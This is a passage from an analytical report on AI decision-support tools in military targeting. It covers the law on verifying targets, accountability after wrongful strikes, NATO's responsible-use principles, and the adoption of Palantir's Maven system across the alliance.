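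The Pentagon could publish how long officers spend on each target. Maven presumably logs when an officer opens a target and when the officer approves it, and Congress would learn more from even the median time between the two than from another assurance that a human decides.

### NATO's research on designing for control

NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025) treats control as something to design into a system well before anyone has to approve a strike. Human systems integration is the practice of designing equipment, tasks, staffing and training together so that a machine suits the people who use it. The report presents the conclusions of a four-year research group. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), the group sat under the Human Factors and Medicine Panel of NATO's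 Science and Technology Organization, which released the report on 14 January 2026.

The report summarised in Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* finds broad consensus that meaningful human control is necessary on future battlefields and that the need for it grows as systems become more autonomous. Its more practical contribution is a model of how different methods of control interact.

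Commanders and designers can change how much control an approval step gives without altering the step itself. Suppose ten reviewers work 12-hour shifts and receive 1,000 proposals a day, which gives them 7.2 minutes for each. If the commander raises the confidence threshold at which the software proposes a site, and the number of proposals falls to 400, the reviewers have 18 minutes for each but never see some genuine targets. If a designer then makes it easier to nominate targets and the number of proposals doubles to 800, the reviewers have only nine minutes for each.

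The reason for involving a person also varies between systems. A logistics tool may need a planner mainly because the software performs badly without one. In targeting, someone has to make legal judgements, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A design that lets the planner glance at the output and correct mistakes later would not work for these judgements, because nobody can undo a strike.

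C2COE (2025), a NATO-accredited centre that studies command and control, asks at which positions armed forces need a human in the loop. Most policies put that person at the final approval. At Minab, the person would have been most useful at the target database in 2019, with the power to correct one entry. By the time anyone had to approve the strike, the coordinates matched a record that looked official.

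### The case for faster decisions

Slower review also leads to deaths, which advocates of human control sometimes neglect. A missile launcher may be visible for ten minutes before it fires and drives away. If review takes half an hour, the launcher will fire and escape, and the deaths its missiles cause matter as much as those from a mistaken strike.

Suppose an army finds 100 suspected launchers. With a two-minute review, it strikes four wrong targets and lets five launchers get away. With a half-hour review, it strikes one wrong target, but 30 launchers get away. If a mistaken strike kills five people on average, the slower review saves 15 people but leaves 25 more launchers in action. If those launchers go on to kill more than 0.6 people each on average (15/25), the slower review leads to more deaths than it prevents.

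All of these figures are invented, and one may reasonably object that an army owes more to civilians it might kill itself than to those it fails to protect. Even so, the argument for speed is strong in this example only because the launchers could get away. It is weaker for fixed sites, such as a naval base or the school in Minab, where taking an extra half-hour makes almost no difference unless someone inside is about to attack.

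Supporters of military AI also argue that an enemy won't wait. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. His example was a weapon with a sensor that detects movement and fires automatically, which is weak evidence about how fast a staff should approve targets. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* also takes competitive pressure seriously, but it calls for international commitments that states can verify, arguing that Western reforms built on meaningful human control are not strategically defensible by themselves. However, it would be extremely difficult to check whether a rival's officers take two minutes or thirty to approve a target.

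A better argument for AI is that it can give people more time to think. Analysts have traditionally spent most of their day collecting data. If software does that for them, they can turn to questions such as whether a strike is necessary and whether its harm is proportionate, which *Targeting at Machine Speed* argues AI should assist with but not take over. Admiral Cooper of Central Command has said that humans will always decide what to shoot, while AI can reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*).

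Whether this happens depends on how commanders use the time they save. An analyst might spend 25 minutes gathering data on each target and five minutes judging it. If software cuts the gathering to five minutes, the analyst can either spend 25 minutes on judgement and assess as many targets as before, or keep judgement at five minutes and assess three times as many.

The figures that officials choose to publicise suggest that much of the time saved has gone into speed and volume. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that coordinating targeting in Central Command's region now took hours instead of weeks, and CSIS reports a tenfold increase in targets per day. No official has published a figure for any extra time spent checking who is inside a target building.

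## Who is accountable when AI advice leads to a wrongful strike?

The law of war lets commanders use software to choose targets, but it leaves the legal duties with people. Three of those duties apply to every strike. The rule of distinction allows forces to attack fighters and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to limit civilian harm.

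All three appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, according to the legal journal *JUSTICE*. But lawyers generally regard the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds every state.

### What it takes to verify a target

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides verification into four steps. Staff gather information about a building, judge how reliable the information is, decide whether the building is legally a military objective, and confirm that the building they are about to hit is the one they assessed. At Minab, the missiles hit the building on the list, but the information about it was years out of date. NATO made the opposite mistake in Belgrade in 1999, when it hit the Chinese embassy after confusing it with another building (Wolf, 2025, *Applying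 Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*).

The duty to verify a target lasts until the attack begins. According to Sari, the Danish and Norwegian military manuals say explicitly that a place on an approved target list is not enough, and that staff must keep reassessing the target on current intelligence. The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Britain's manual takes this to include anyone with some discretion over how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier. An operator who can reject a software proposal probably has that discretion.

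A strike on a wrong target does not prove that anyone broke the law. The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol rejected a draft that required attackers to "ensure" that targets were military, and instead required them to do what is feasible. In Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Suppose a slower setting halves the number of civilian sites that a tool wrongly proposes as targets. The setting prevents 100 errors per 1,000 proposals if 200 would have been wrong, but only five if ten would have been wrong, and in that case the law may no longer require the same delay.

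No one has set how many hours of delay are justified to save a life, so commanders have wide discretion. But they cannot weigh delay against lives without knowing how often the tool is wrong, and Wolf treats measuring its error rate as the first precaution to take.

States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. A 60 per cent chance that a building is a command post would meet Norway's standard but probably not France's. Sari considers any fixed threshold a mistake, because the certainty required depends on what the attacker stands to gain and how much harm an error would cause. Human Rights Watch fears that states will substitute a program's probabilities for this legal judgement.

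### Can a reasonable commander rely on AI?

Courts judge attackers by what they could reasonably have believed at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) traces this test to the Nuremberg trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944. The judges held that the destruction was not criminal because he had acted on his own judgement and the information he had. In a later case about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

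An AI output can be part of that information. Few people would fault a commander who used a tool with a good record on similar targets and had staff confirm the result with a recent picture. Using the output alone is much harder to defend. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that relying on a single system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law.

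Trabucco and Larsen add that a commander must stop using a system as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if superiors have ordered its use. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), the legal scholar Natali Gbele argues that commanders must verify the reliability of the AI system as well as the target. No commander can do this alone in the middle of a war, so somebody has to test the system beforehand and give commanders the results in a form they can use, as Trabucco and Larsen recommend for Denmark.

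A good test record still leaves questions about the particular target. Voss (2025) argues in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* that a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the sources and methods behind an assessment, the remaining uncertainties and other possible explanations. A score alone, such as 91 out of 100, does not provide this information.

The same test could one day count against a commander who refuses to use AI. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor concluded that commanders must have their forces use available technical means to identify targets. If a tool reliably finds schools that analysts miss, not using it may be unreasonable. Trabucco and Larsen expect better AI to lead people to demand more certainty, but warn that it could also make commanders too cautious or too trusting.

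The hardest part of the test to apply may be deciding what information was "available". The analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab was available to the United States, but apparently not to the officer who approved the strike. The same committee said that a commander must also set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. Failing to connect the analyst's tool to the target database could therefore breach the law even if the approving officer acted reasonably. Gbele also cites the argument that journalists identified the school from open sources, so military staff could presumably have done the same.

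### Must states review software that only advises?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a legal review long before any strike. A state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Some countries had wanted an international body to conduct these reviews, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, but the treaty left them to each state. It does not require states to publish the results. The United States reviews its weapons although it is not a party to the treaty.

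An autonomous weapon clearly needs a review, because it is a weapon. The dispute is over whether software that recommends a target is a "means or method of warfare", which the treaty does not define. Trabucco and Larsen set out four tests proposed by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska:

- whether the software could make it harder for the state to obey the law of war;
- whether it is integral to military decisions;
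- whether it gives commanders intelligence to act on, beyond displaying information;
- whether its intended use contributes to harm on the battlefield.

A program that ranks buildings for bombing meets all four tests, while one that schedules truck repairs probably meets none. A state can therefore use the tests to review some decision support systems without reviewing all of its software.

Trabucco and Larsen reply that armed forces already test new software thoroughly when they buy it, and could add a legal check tailored to software that is not a weapon. They accept that without a formal review, the software may get less scrutiny under the law of war. This concession matters because purchasing tests usually measure whether a product meets its specification. Suppose a trial covers 1,000 buildings, 40 of which are schools. A tool that mistakes every school for a barracks and gets everything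 else right scores 96 per cent. It would pass a contract that required 95 per cent, so a lawyer ought to check which buildings it got wrong.

Formal reviews can miss later changes to a system and the ways people use it. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) points out that armies adapt civilian software, that models can change after deployment, and that users find new purposes for them. Its example is Maven, which operators first used for video analysis and later for targeting. A review of the original tool would reveal little about the current one, and the Pentagon's replacement of Maven's language models in 2026 raises the same problem. Assaad and Dorsey also think Israel's Lavender and Gospel could have passed a formal review, because the problem was mostly how the army used them.

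A review that only declares a tool lawful is therefore of limited value. Buchan argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that reviews should help inform commanders how to use AI lawfully. For example, a reviewer might approve a ranking tool only for sites that staff have checked within six months. This condition would also help after a wrongful strike, because investigators could ask who had ignored it.

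### A clinic listed as a radio station

Suppose an army bombs a building that its target database lists as a militia radio station. The building has been a clinic for three years, and the strike kills 31 people.

A soldier reported the clinic two years ago, but the report is still in a backlog at the office that owns the database. The developer of the ranking software knew from its own tests that the software often missed changes in a building's use, and said so on page 212 of the manual. The army's purchasing office tested only speed and overall accuracy. The team that installed the software left the date of the last check off the approval screen.

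The software gave the site 91 points out of 100, and the operator forwarded it after 40 seconds. The legal adviser cleared the site based on a file that listed no civilians. The commander, who had ordered a second review only for sites scoring below 80, approved the strike.

| Who | Possible fault | Most likely route | Where proof may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Left the report unread | Military discipline | The office had 6,000 reports and four staff |
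| Developer | Supplied a tool with a known weakness | Contract claim by the army | The manual disclosed it, and the tool met the specification |
| Buyer | Did not test for the weakness | Discipline | Purchasing rules did not require that test |
| Installer | Left the date off the screen | Contract claim or discipline | Nobody had asked for the date |
| Operator | Forwarded the site without checking it | Discipline | Superiors had set the pace, and nothing on the screen looked wrong |
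| Legal adviser | Accepted the claim that no civilians were present | Discipline | The file gave no reason for doubt |
| Commander | Let a score replace a second look | Discipline, or prosecution if reckless | A prosecutor must show what the commander knew about the risk |
| State | Did not do everything feasible to verify the target | State responsibility | The state holds most of the evidence |

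*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) points out that when AI is used in decisions to go to war, attention goes to developers and users and rarely to the installers who fit the software into an organisation. In this case, the missing date may have done as much damage as the weakness in the software.

Very few of these people could be held criminally liable. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a serious violation of the laws of war is a war crime only if the person acted deliberately or recklessly. Recklessness means, roughly, knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Nobody who handled the strike knew about the clinic. The commander comes closest to recklessness, but a prosecutor would need more evidence, such as proof that the commander had read page 212. A report from the previous week that the same software had mistaken a school for a barracks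 would be even stronger evidence.

Contract law mainly protects the army. If the developer had hidden its test results, the army might recover money, but the families of the dead have no contract to sue under. This developer would argue that it delivered what the army ordered and that the army was responsible for the data. Palantir made a similar argument after Minab.

In theory, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible because it answers for the acts of its armed forces, even if nobody identifies a guilty officer. Its failures can also be considered together. The unread report, the untested weakness and the missing date might each be forgivable, but together they are strong evidence that the army did not do everything feasible. Human Rights Watch says that a government in breach owes full reparation, including compensation, and must investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute.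 Enforcing these duties is difficult because few courts will hear a foreign family's claim over a wartime strike.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the phrase "responsibility gap" for harm done by learning machines whose behaviour their makers and users could not predict. With decision support, the worry is that so many people and programs shape a strike that nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

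The usual answer is that the commander is accountable. Assaad and Dorsey write that command responsibility persists whatever technology a force uses. Trabucco and Larsen conclude that an Israeli commander could not escape blame for civilian deaths by saying that the Gospel had recommended the target, since people at several levels authorise each one.

This settles who has the duty, but not whether anyone can be punished for failing in it. Under the narrower criminal-law meaning of "command responsibility", superiors are guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and there probably was none in the clinic case. The commander could still be guilty of personal recklessness, but prosecutors would again face the problem of proving what the commander knew. The ICRC firmly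 rejects the idea that responsibility can pass to a machine, but accepts that these systems may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

The accountability gap existed before AI. The strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three people. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign advised against holding the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid China $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million for the victims. These measures provided some of the accountability that criminal law could not. The gap is also partly deliberate, because states did not want to criminalize honest mistakes.

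AI can widen the accountability gap. When software divides a decision among more people and gives each of them less time, fewer of them know enough to count as reckless. Commanders also have a reason not to ask for a tool's error rate, because one who never asks is harder to convict than one who reads it and goes ahead. The duty Gbele describes, to check the system, would weaken the excuse of not knowing, especially in disciplinary cases, where negligence can be enough. She also objects to calling Minab a "human error", because the label draws attention to the last person in the chain and away from the systems that shaped the decision.

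### Records that would make responsibility traceable

Many of the gaps in proof in the clinic case are gaps in evidence, which an army can close by keeping better records. Assaad and Dorsey want designers to build in the means of auditing a system from the start. For the clinic, investigators would need at least:

- the target entry as it stood that day, with its sources and any unread reports about the same location;
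- the versions of the software and its models, their settings and their test results, with a list of who received those results;
- the approval screen exactly as the operator saw it;
- the time of each action, including every warning that someone dismissed;
- the commander's order about scores, with its date and author;
- a short reason for the approval, written before the strike.

The last item would take the most staff time. At 30 seconds each, written reasons for 1,000 targets would take a little over eight hours, or about one person's working day. An army that can strike 1,000 targets can spare that time. The reasons would be more informative if the form asked what evidence, other than the score, showed that the site was still in military use, and even a blank answer would be useful to investigators.

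The command under investigation should not be the one that keeps the records. After Minab, Central Command held both the evidence and the investigation report. An inspector outside the chain of command could automatically receive a copy of the records, which would protect secret sources without leaving the command in sole control. The campaign group Article 36 wants states to go further and disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm that results.

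Even with perfect logs, investigators may not be able to tell why a model produced a particular score. But if the army has kept the exact software and data, they can rerun the case with one thing changed. If the clinic's score falls from 91 to 20 when they remove the old entry, they know the entry drove the recommendation. If it stays at 91 when they add the soldier's report, clearing the backlog would not have lowered the score, and the developer and the purchasing office have more to explain.

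## What has NATO agreed about responsible use, and can 32 members share one system?

In the invented clinic case, one army owned the database, the software and the aircraft. In a NATO operation, these could belong to different countries. One member's drone might film a building, another's analysts describe it, NATO's software rank it as a target, and a third member's pilot bomb it. NATO's members have agreed on principles for using AI and have bought a shared system, but each still applies its own rules on when its forces may strike.

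### Six principles

NATO set out the Principles of Responsible Use in its first AI strategy, in October 2021. They apply to every type of AI application at every stage of its life. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what each principle would require of software that proposes targets.

| Principle | What members committed to | What it would ask of targeting software |
|---|---|---|
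| Lawfulness | Following national and international law, including the law of war and human rights law where they apply | Staff can still verify each target as the law requires |
| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | A named person answers for each approval, and ideally for each database entry |
| Explainability and traceability | AI that is appropriately understandable and open to review | The officer can see why the software proposed a site and how old the evidence is |
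| Reliability | Well-defined uses, with testing for those uses throughout the system's life | Testers try the software on the terrain and targets it will meet, and again after each update |
| Governability | The ability to detect unintended consequences and switch the system off | Staff notice when errors rise, and can work without the software |
| Bias mitigation | Active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data | Developers check whether the software wrongly flags some groups or districts more often than others |

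None of NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use requires a person to approve a strike. The closest is the commitment to "clear human responsibility", which a member could arguably meet by naming one officer to answer for a thousand strikes a day. Three of the Principles also contain the qualifier "appropriate" or "appropriately", which NATO does not define, so that wording is as hard to enforce as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

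The Principles' loose wording is defensible, because they have to cover both software that schedules truck repairs and software that proposes bombing targets, and every member had to accept them. NATO calls them a baseline and leaves existing obligations untouched, so a member with stricter rules keeps those rules. Members probably would not have agreed otherwise, but this also means that the Principles do little to bring national rules closer together.

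None of NATO's principles specifically addresses out-of-date data, the main problem at Minab. An officer could cite the traceability principle to ask where an entry came from, or the reliability principle to ask whether anyone had tested the software on old records. But a supplier could answer, as Palantir did, that it is not responsible for the data.

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 partly closes this gap. It keeps the six Principles and adds that responsible AI requires quality data. It also calls for facilities to test whether an application is safe and meets the Principles. Yet it describes it as vital to use generative AI and similar technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible", and offers no guidance on what to do when an application is ready before its tests are.

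As CSIS pointed out, NATO would have to provide detailed guidance on each principle. It gave much of that job to a new board.

### A review board without a veto

Defence ministers endorsed the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. Each member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. NATO (2022) says the board's job is to turn the Principles into standards and toolkits, guide NATO's own bodies in using them, and give members a place to compare practice.

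The board's most important product was to be a certification standard for responsible AI. The board first met on 7 February 2023 to begin work, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, includes that meeting but no finished standard or toolkit. The 2024 strategy still listed standards and assessment templates among the results NATO hoped for. Staff may be using drafts internally, but companies and the public have no published standard to judge a system against.

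Even a finished standard might not keep a bad tool out of service. NATO planned it as a process standard, which covers how a team works. A team could follow it fully, defining its users and documenting its tests, and still produce software that mistakes schools for barracks. To set a standard for the product, someone would have to decide how many such mistakes are acceptable.

The board's published remit gives it no power to block a system. Project leaders in NATO's own bodies periodically assess themselves against the Principles. Those bodies must comply with the certification standard once it exists, but members can choose whether to use any of the board's work. NATO instructed the board not to create "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

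Self-assessment can help, because a team that has to write down how its tool might fail may notice a problem. But the team's leader also has a deadline and a commander waiting for the tool. An assessor from another NATO body who had the authority to delay deployment until the team answered a question would be a much stronger check.

NATO already has a body of that kind for security, the Security Accreditation Board, which decides whether a system may operate on the classified network. Maven needed its approval. Accreditors assess whether outsiders could access the system or secrets could leak. Their approval doesn't establish that the data is current, so a secure system can still display a five-year-old record of a building that has since become a school.

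At the 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which members aim to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months at most. The plan encourages members to commit resources and accept risk. It also envisages NATO "standards of approval" for new products. These would be an obvious place to require proof that a product meets the Principles, but NATO's description of the plan does not mention such a requirement.

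### How NATO bought Maven

NATO moved much faster on Maven than on the certification standard. Its procurement agency, NCIA, finalised the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after outlining the requirement (*NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). NCIA called this one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history. It bought the system for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium.

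Members agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition. A SHAPE representative told Janes, the defence publisher, that Maven was already in use in nine NATO countries. This was a reasonable argument for buying quickly, since the system worked and several members already knew it. However, a competition would have forced NATO to state what it needed and compare how well different products met those needs, including how they handled doubtful data.

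NATO tested Maven over the following year, including in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence. According to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, having met all of the command's requirements. It also received full accreditation for the classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the American director of NATO's Task Force Maven, said this allowed NATO to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

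Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published on 30 November, mentions only that Maven reached initial operating capability earlier in the year. The two descriptions may refer to different milestones, since software can meet every technical requirement long before most staff know how to use it.

In its 2021 strategy, NATO promised to conduct appropriate risk or impact assessments before deploying AI. The announcements about Maven cover speed, security and compatibility, but none mentions such an assessment or a test against the six Principles. NATO may have done both without publicising them. If so, even a short public summary would help to answer the critics and help smaller members decide how far to rely on the system.

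Maven has grown since its purchase. David told a conference in Brussels in June that his team of eight had integrated 15 systems in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. He described the aim as a multinational "kill chain" connecting sensors to weapons. Military staff had also built about 50 applications on Maven, and he expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year. NATO plans to extend Maven from Allied Command Operations to the whole organisation.

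Forces News describes Maven as a smartphone for AI, to which users can add apps from many sources. This is a good way to let people who understand a problem solve it themselves, but it is hard to reconcile with the reliability principle, which calls for explicit, well-defined uses and testing for each. Maven as a whole has no single use to test, so someone has to test the individual apps.

If testing one app properly took one person ten working days, David's team of eight could test 50 apps in about three months, provided it did nothing else. Testing 300 apps would take more than a year and a half, without counting repeat tests after each update. Most apps probably don't need ten days, since a tool that formats briefing slides can do little harm. NATO could sort apps by risk and spend the time on those that affect targeting, but a harmless app may become risky if its output is later used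 to build a target list.

### The officers who prefer PowerPoint

David says that NATO's generals and admirals support Maven and that the resistance comes from what he calls the "frozen middle", officers of about his own rank who would rather stick with PowerPoint. He considers their attitude understandable but dangerous.

The only evidence for this is the impression of one colonel whose job is to spread the system, but the claim is plausible. A general sees a finished map, while lower-ranking officers have to move the data, retrain the staff and explain any errors in the map. Some of them may dislike change, and others may be reluctant because nobody has shown them how often the software is wrong.

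Those two groups need different treatment. NATO could find out how large each is by showing sceptical officers Maven's results on problems like their own, including the failures. Officers who then started using Maven had probably been waiting for evidence. The West Point cadets were similarly more willing to follow an adviser they believed was well tested. If most of the sceptical officers ignored good results and went back to their slides, algorithm aversion would be the better explanation.

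Senior leaders' enthusiasm deserves the same scrutiny. Vice Admiral Morley gave Janes a more cautious view as Maven spread to NATO's operational headquarters. He said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" and had to be careful about how the system took data in and drew data out.

In November 2026, David led what Forces News calls the first AI wargame of its kind for NATO, at Oxford Brookes University. In the experiment, NATO worked with AI agents (programs that can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one) to practise countering Russian aggression at great speed. Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* also reports that NATO has doubled its number of software engineers for the Maven roll-out.

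A wargame is a sensible place to try such agents because their mistakes there don't kill anyone. Commanders can replay the same crisis many times and see which plans fail. But a simulated Russia behaves according to the assumptions of its designers or those built into the models behind it, so a plan that wins fifty games may have done so only by exploiting an error in the simulation.

The problem is worse if similar software plays both sides. In Steadfast Deterrence 2026, Maven automated part of the exercise script and the responses of the opposing force. If one language model generates the enemy's moves and a closely related model advises the commander, the second may predict the first unusually well because both were trained on much of the same text. Having Russian-speaking intelligence officers play the enemy in some rounds would show how much the advice depends on that advantage.

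### What members cannot show each other

Forces News reports that all 32 members have access to Maven. As in the American version, however, what users see depends on their permissions.

One member's intelligence service might learn from a secret source that a disused arms factory now shelters refugees, and mark the report for national use only. A planner from another member who opened the site in Maven would still see an arms factory. The access controls would have worked as intended, but the planner would lack information that an ally already had. Unlike the analyst's note about Minab, this warning would not reach the planner even if every system were connected.

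The owner of the report could share its conclusion and withhold the source, for example by adding a "no-strike" mark with a telephone number. The mark would be enough to make the planner stop. An enemy who saw it might still work out that somebody nearby was passing on information, and other members might suspect that a country was using unexplained marks to protect its own business interests. But these risks seem manageable compared with the risk of bombing a refugee shelter.

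Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, reportedly said in November 2026 that outdated security rules hinder NATO's use of AI by limiting the classified information members can share. Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) reported the remark, citing the outlet Rapporteur. Sputnik belongs to the Russian state and has an interest in showing NATO in difficulty. The remark is credible mainly because another senior NATO official said something similar on the record in May.

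Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine, directs NATO's intelligence policy. He told a conference in Denver that NATO has to combine commercial, national and partner data across 32 national classification systems, under legal frameworks that mostly predate the technology. Wentling (2026), in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, reports that he admitted members currently share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds.

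A workaround may get an urgent picture to a commander, but it tends to depend on the two people who arranged it. It can also remove the record of where the picture's data came from and how it was processed. Agreements between pairs of countries would be more durable, but covering every pair among 32 members would take 496 agreements (32 × 31 / 2). With one common standard, each member would only have to translate its own system into that standard once.

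On 25 November Vandier presented the members with plans for a "combat cloud", a shared network for military data and software. La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026) reports that the network is due to start operating in 2027 and draws on lessons from Ukraine. It could carry far more data between members, but it won't by itself make intelligence services more willing to release their reports.

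### When two national models disagree

Members' AI models can also produce conflicting results, a problem that better classification rules would not solve. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, Lynch describes two members that each train a model on their own pictures, using their own labels, and then send a NATO commander contradictory reports. He asks which one the commander should use, "on what basis, with what confidence?"

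The contradiction may arise only because the two countries define "military vehicle" differently. The common label categories that NATO's data architecture calls for would settle this quickly.

Confidence scores are harder to compare. Suppose the first model reports a missile launcher with 90 per cent confidence, while the second reports a farm vehicle with 80 per cent. In tests on similar pictures, the first model was right 70 per cent of the time when it gave a score of 90, and the second was right 85 per cent of the time when it gave a score of 80. The second report therefore deserves more trust, but a commander without the test results can't know this and might believe the first.

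Lynch wants members to agree on how they train and document models, how they attribute AI products, and how much confidence each purpose requires. The first two would let the commander's staff investigate the disagreement. Agreeing on confidence levels is harder, because a score of 80 may be high enough to send a drone for another look but far too low for a strike. Lynch thinks the next three years will determine whether NATO sets such standards before or after the technology develops beyond what its present rules can handle.

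A contradiction does not always mean the system is faulty, though. When two models disagree about a farm vehicle, the commander has a good reason to look again. If all 32 members used the same model and the same database entry, they would agree but might all be wrong. NATO therefore needs common labels and test methods more than a common model.

### Depending on one supplier

Much of the public argument in Europe about Maven concerns its maker, Palantir. Vandier told Politico that Europe has no viable alternative to the company's technology, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. The Dutch parliament has nevertheless called for an alternative within two years.

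David has tried to reassure the critics. In a post quoted in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan), he wrote that NATO owns its version and keeps its data on its own servers in its own data centres. Maven can also run models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. He told his Brussels audience that a misinformation campaign had misled the public about Palantir, and that "there's nothing negative" about the system.

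His technical points address some of the worries. Keeping the data in NATO's own buildings makes it harder for a supplier or foreign government to read or remove it, and because NATO can switch models, it need not depend on one AI laboratory. But a headquarters also needs repairs, security updates and engineers who understand the code. Without them, Maven might work well for months, until a member bought a new radar whose data it could not read.

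Each addition would also make Palantir harder to leave. Replacing a language model may take a few weeks of testing, but replacing the platform would mean reconnecting 15 systems, rebuilding about 50 applications and retraining everyone who uses them, and those numbers are growing. NATO could limit this dependence by keeping its data in open formats and periodically checking that it can move one real application to another platform.

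The United States influences other parts of the system too. Tucker (2026) reports in *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* that in September 2026 Amazon's cloud business became the first provider approved to handle sensitive data for all NATO members. Washington also decides which allies may use the AI models with the strongest hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that allies discussed the dispute over this control only informally at the Ankara summit in July.

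According to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026), European governments assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the Principles. It argues that, to compete with China, Washington has since set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. If so, European buyers can no longer assume that American products meet NATO's standards. The lack of a certification standard then matters more, because buyers would need to write the requirements into contracts and test for them.

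France is developing Arcadia, an alternative to Maven, with companies that include Mistral, Thales, Safran and Airbus. The French army planned to try it at a NATO exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026, according to Euronews (2026). General Patrick Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look elsewhere.

Germany is wary of that solution too. The Next Web's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* says Germany accepts that it must share information with the French system so that anything it builds later can work alongside it. For Germany, a French supplier may raise some of the same questions as an American one about who controls the updates.

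Using several systems would give NATO a fallback and a way to cross-check results, but it would also create more points at which data could lose a date or warning as it moved between systems. *AI and Allied Defence*, a GLOBSEC US Foundation paper on NATO and the European Union, argues that the greatest risk is "unmanaged decoupling" rather than the existence of competing approaches. NATO's common standards for security labels, which any compliant system can read, show how members can manage that risk. NATO could set similar standards for quality metadata, such as the date of the last check.

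### Whose rule governs a shared strike?

Members could solve all of these problems and still disagree about when to strike. Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act. His main concern is that autonomous weapons on a shared network might act before any commander could ask whose rules applied. Decision support leaves more time for that question, but a commander with 43 seconds for each target is unlikely to check another country's policy.

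Oktenli identifies three parties who might be accountable for such a strike: the state whose weapon carried it out, the state whose sensors and data led to it, and the commander who set the threshold. Nobody has decided in advance which it would be. He proposes that each state declare its limits in a form that software can read. The shared system would apply the strictest limit and record which one it used, and allies would rehearse their disagreements in exercises.

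In an invented example, Ally A will strike only if the latest picture is less than 24 hours old, but it lets a headquarters accept up to five expected civilian deaths. Ally B accepts pictures up to 72 hours old, but requires approval from its capital if it expects any civilian deaths.

| Site | Age of picture | Expected civilian deaths | Ally A's rule | Ally B's rule | Strictest limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
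| Rocket launcher in a barn | 10 hours | 3 | Strike | Ask the capital | Ask the capital |
| Ammunition store in a quarry | 48 hours | 0 | Get a new picture | Strike | Get a new picture |
| Command post in a wood | 10 hours | 0 | Strike | Strike | Strike |

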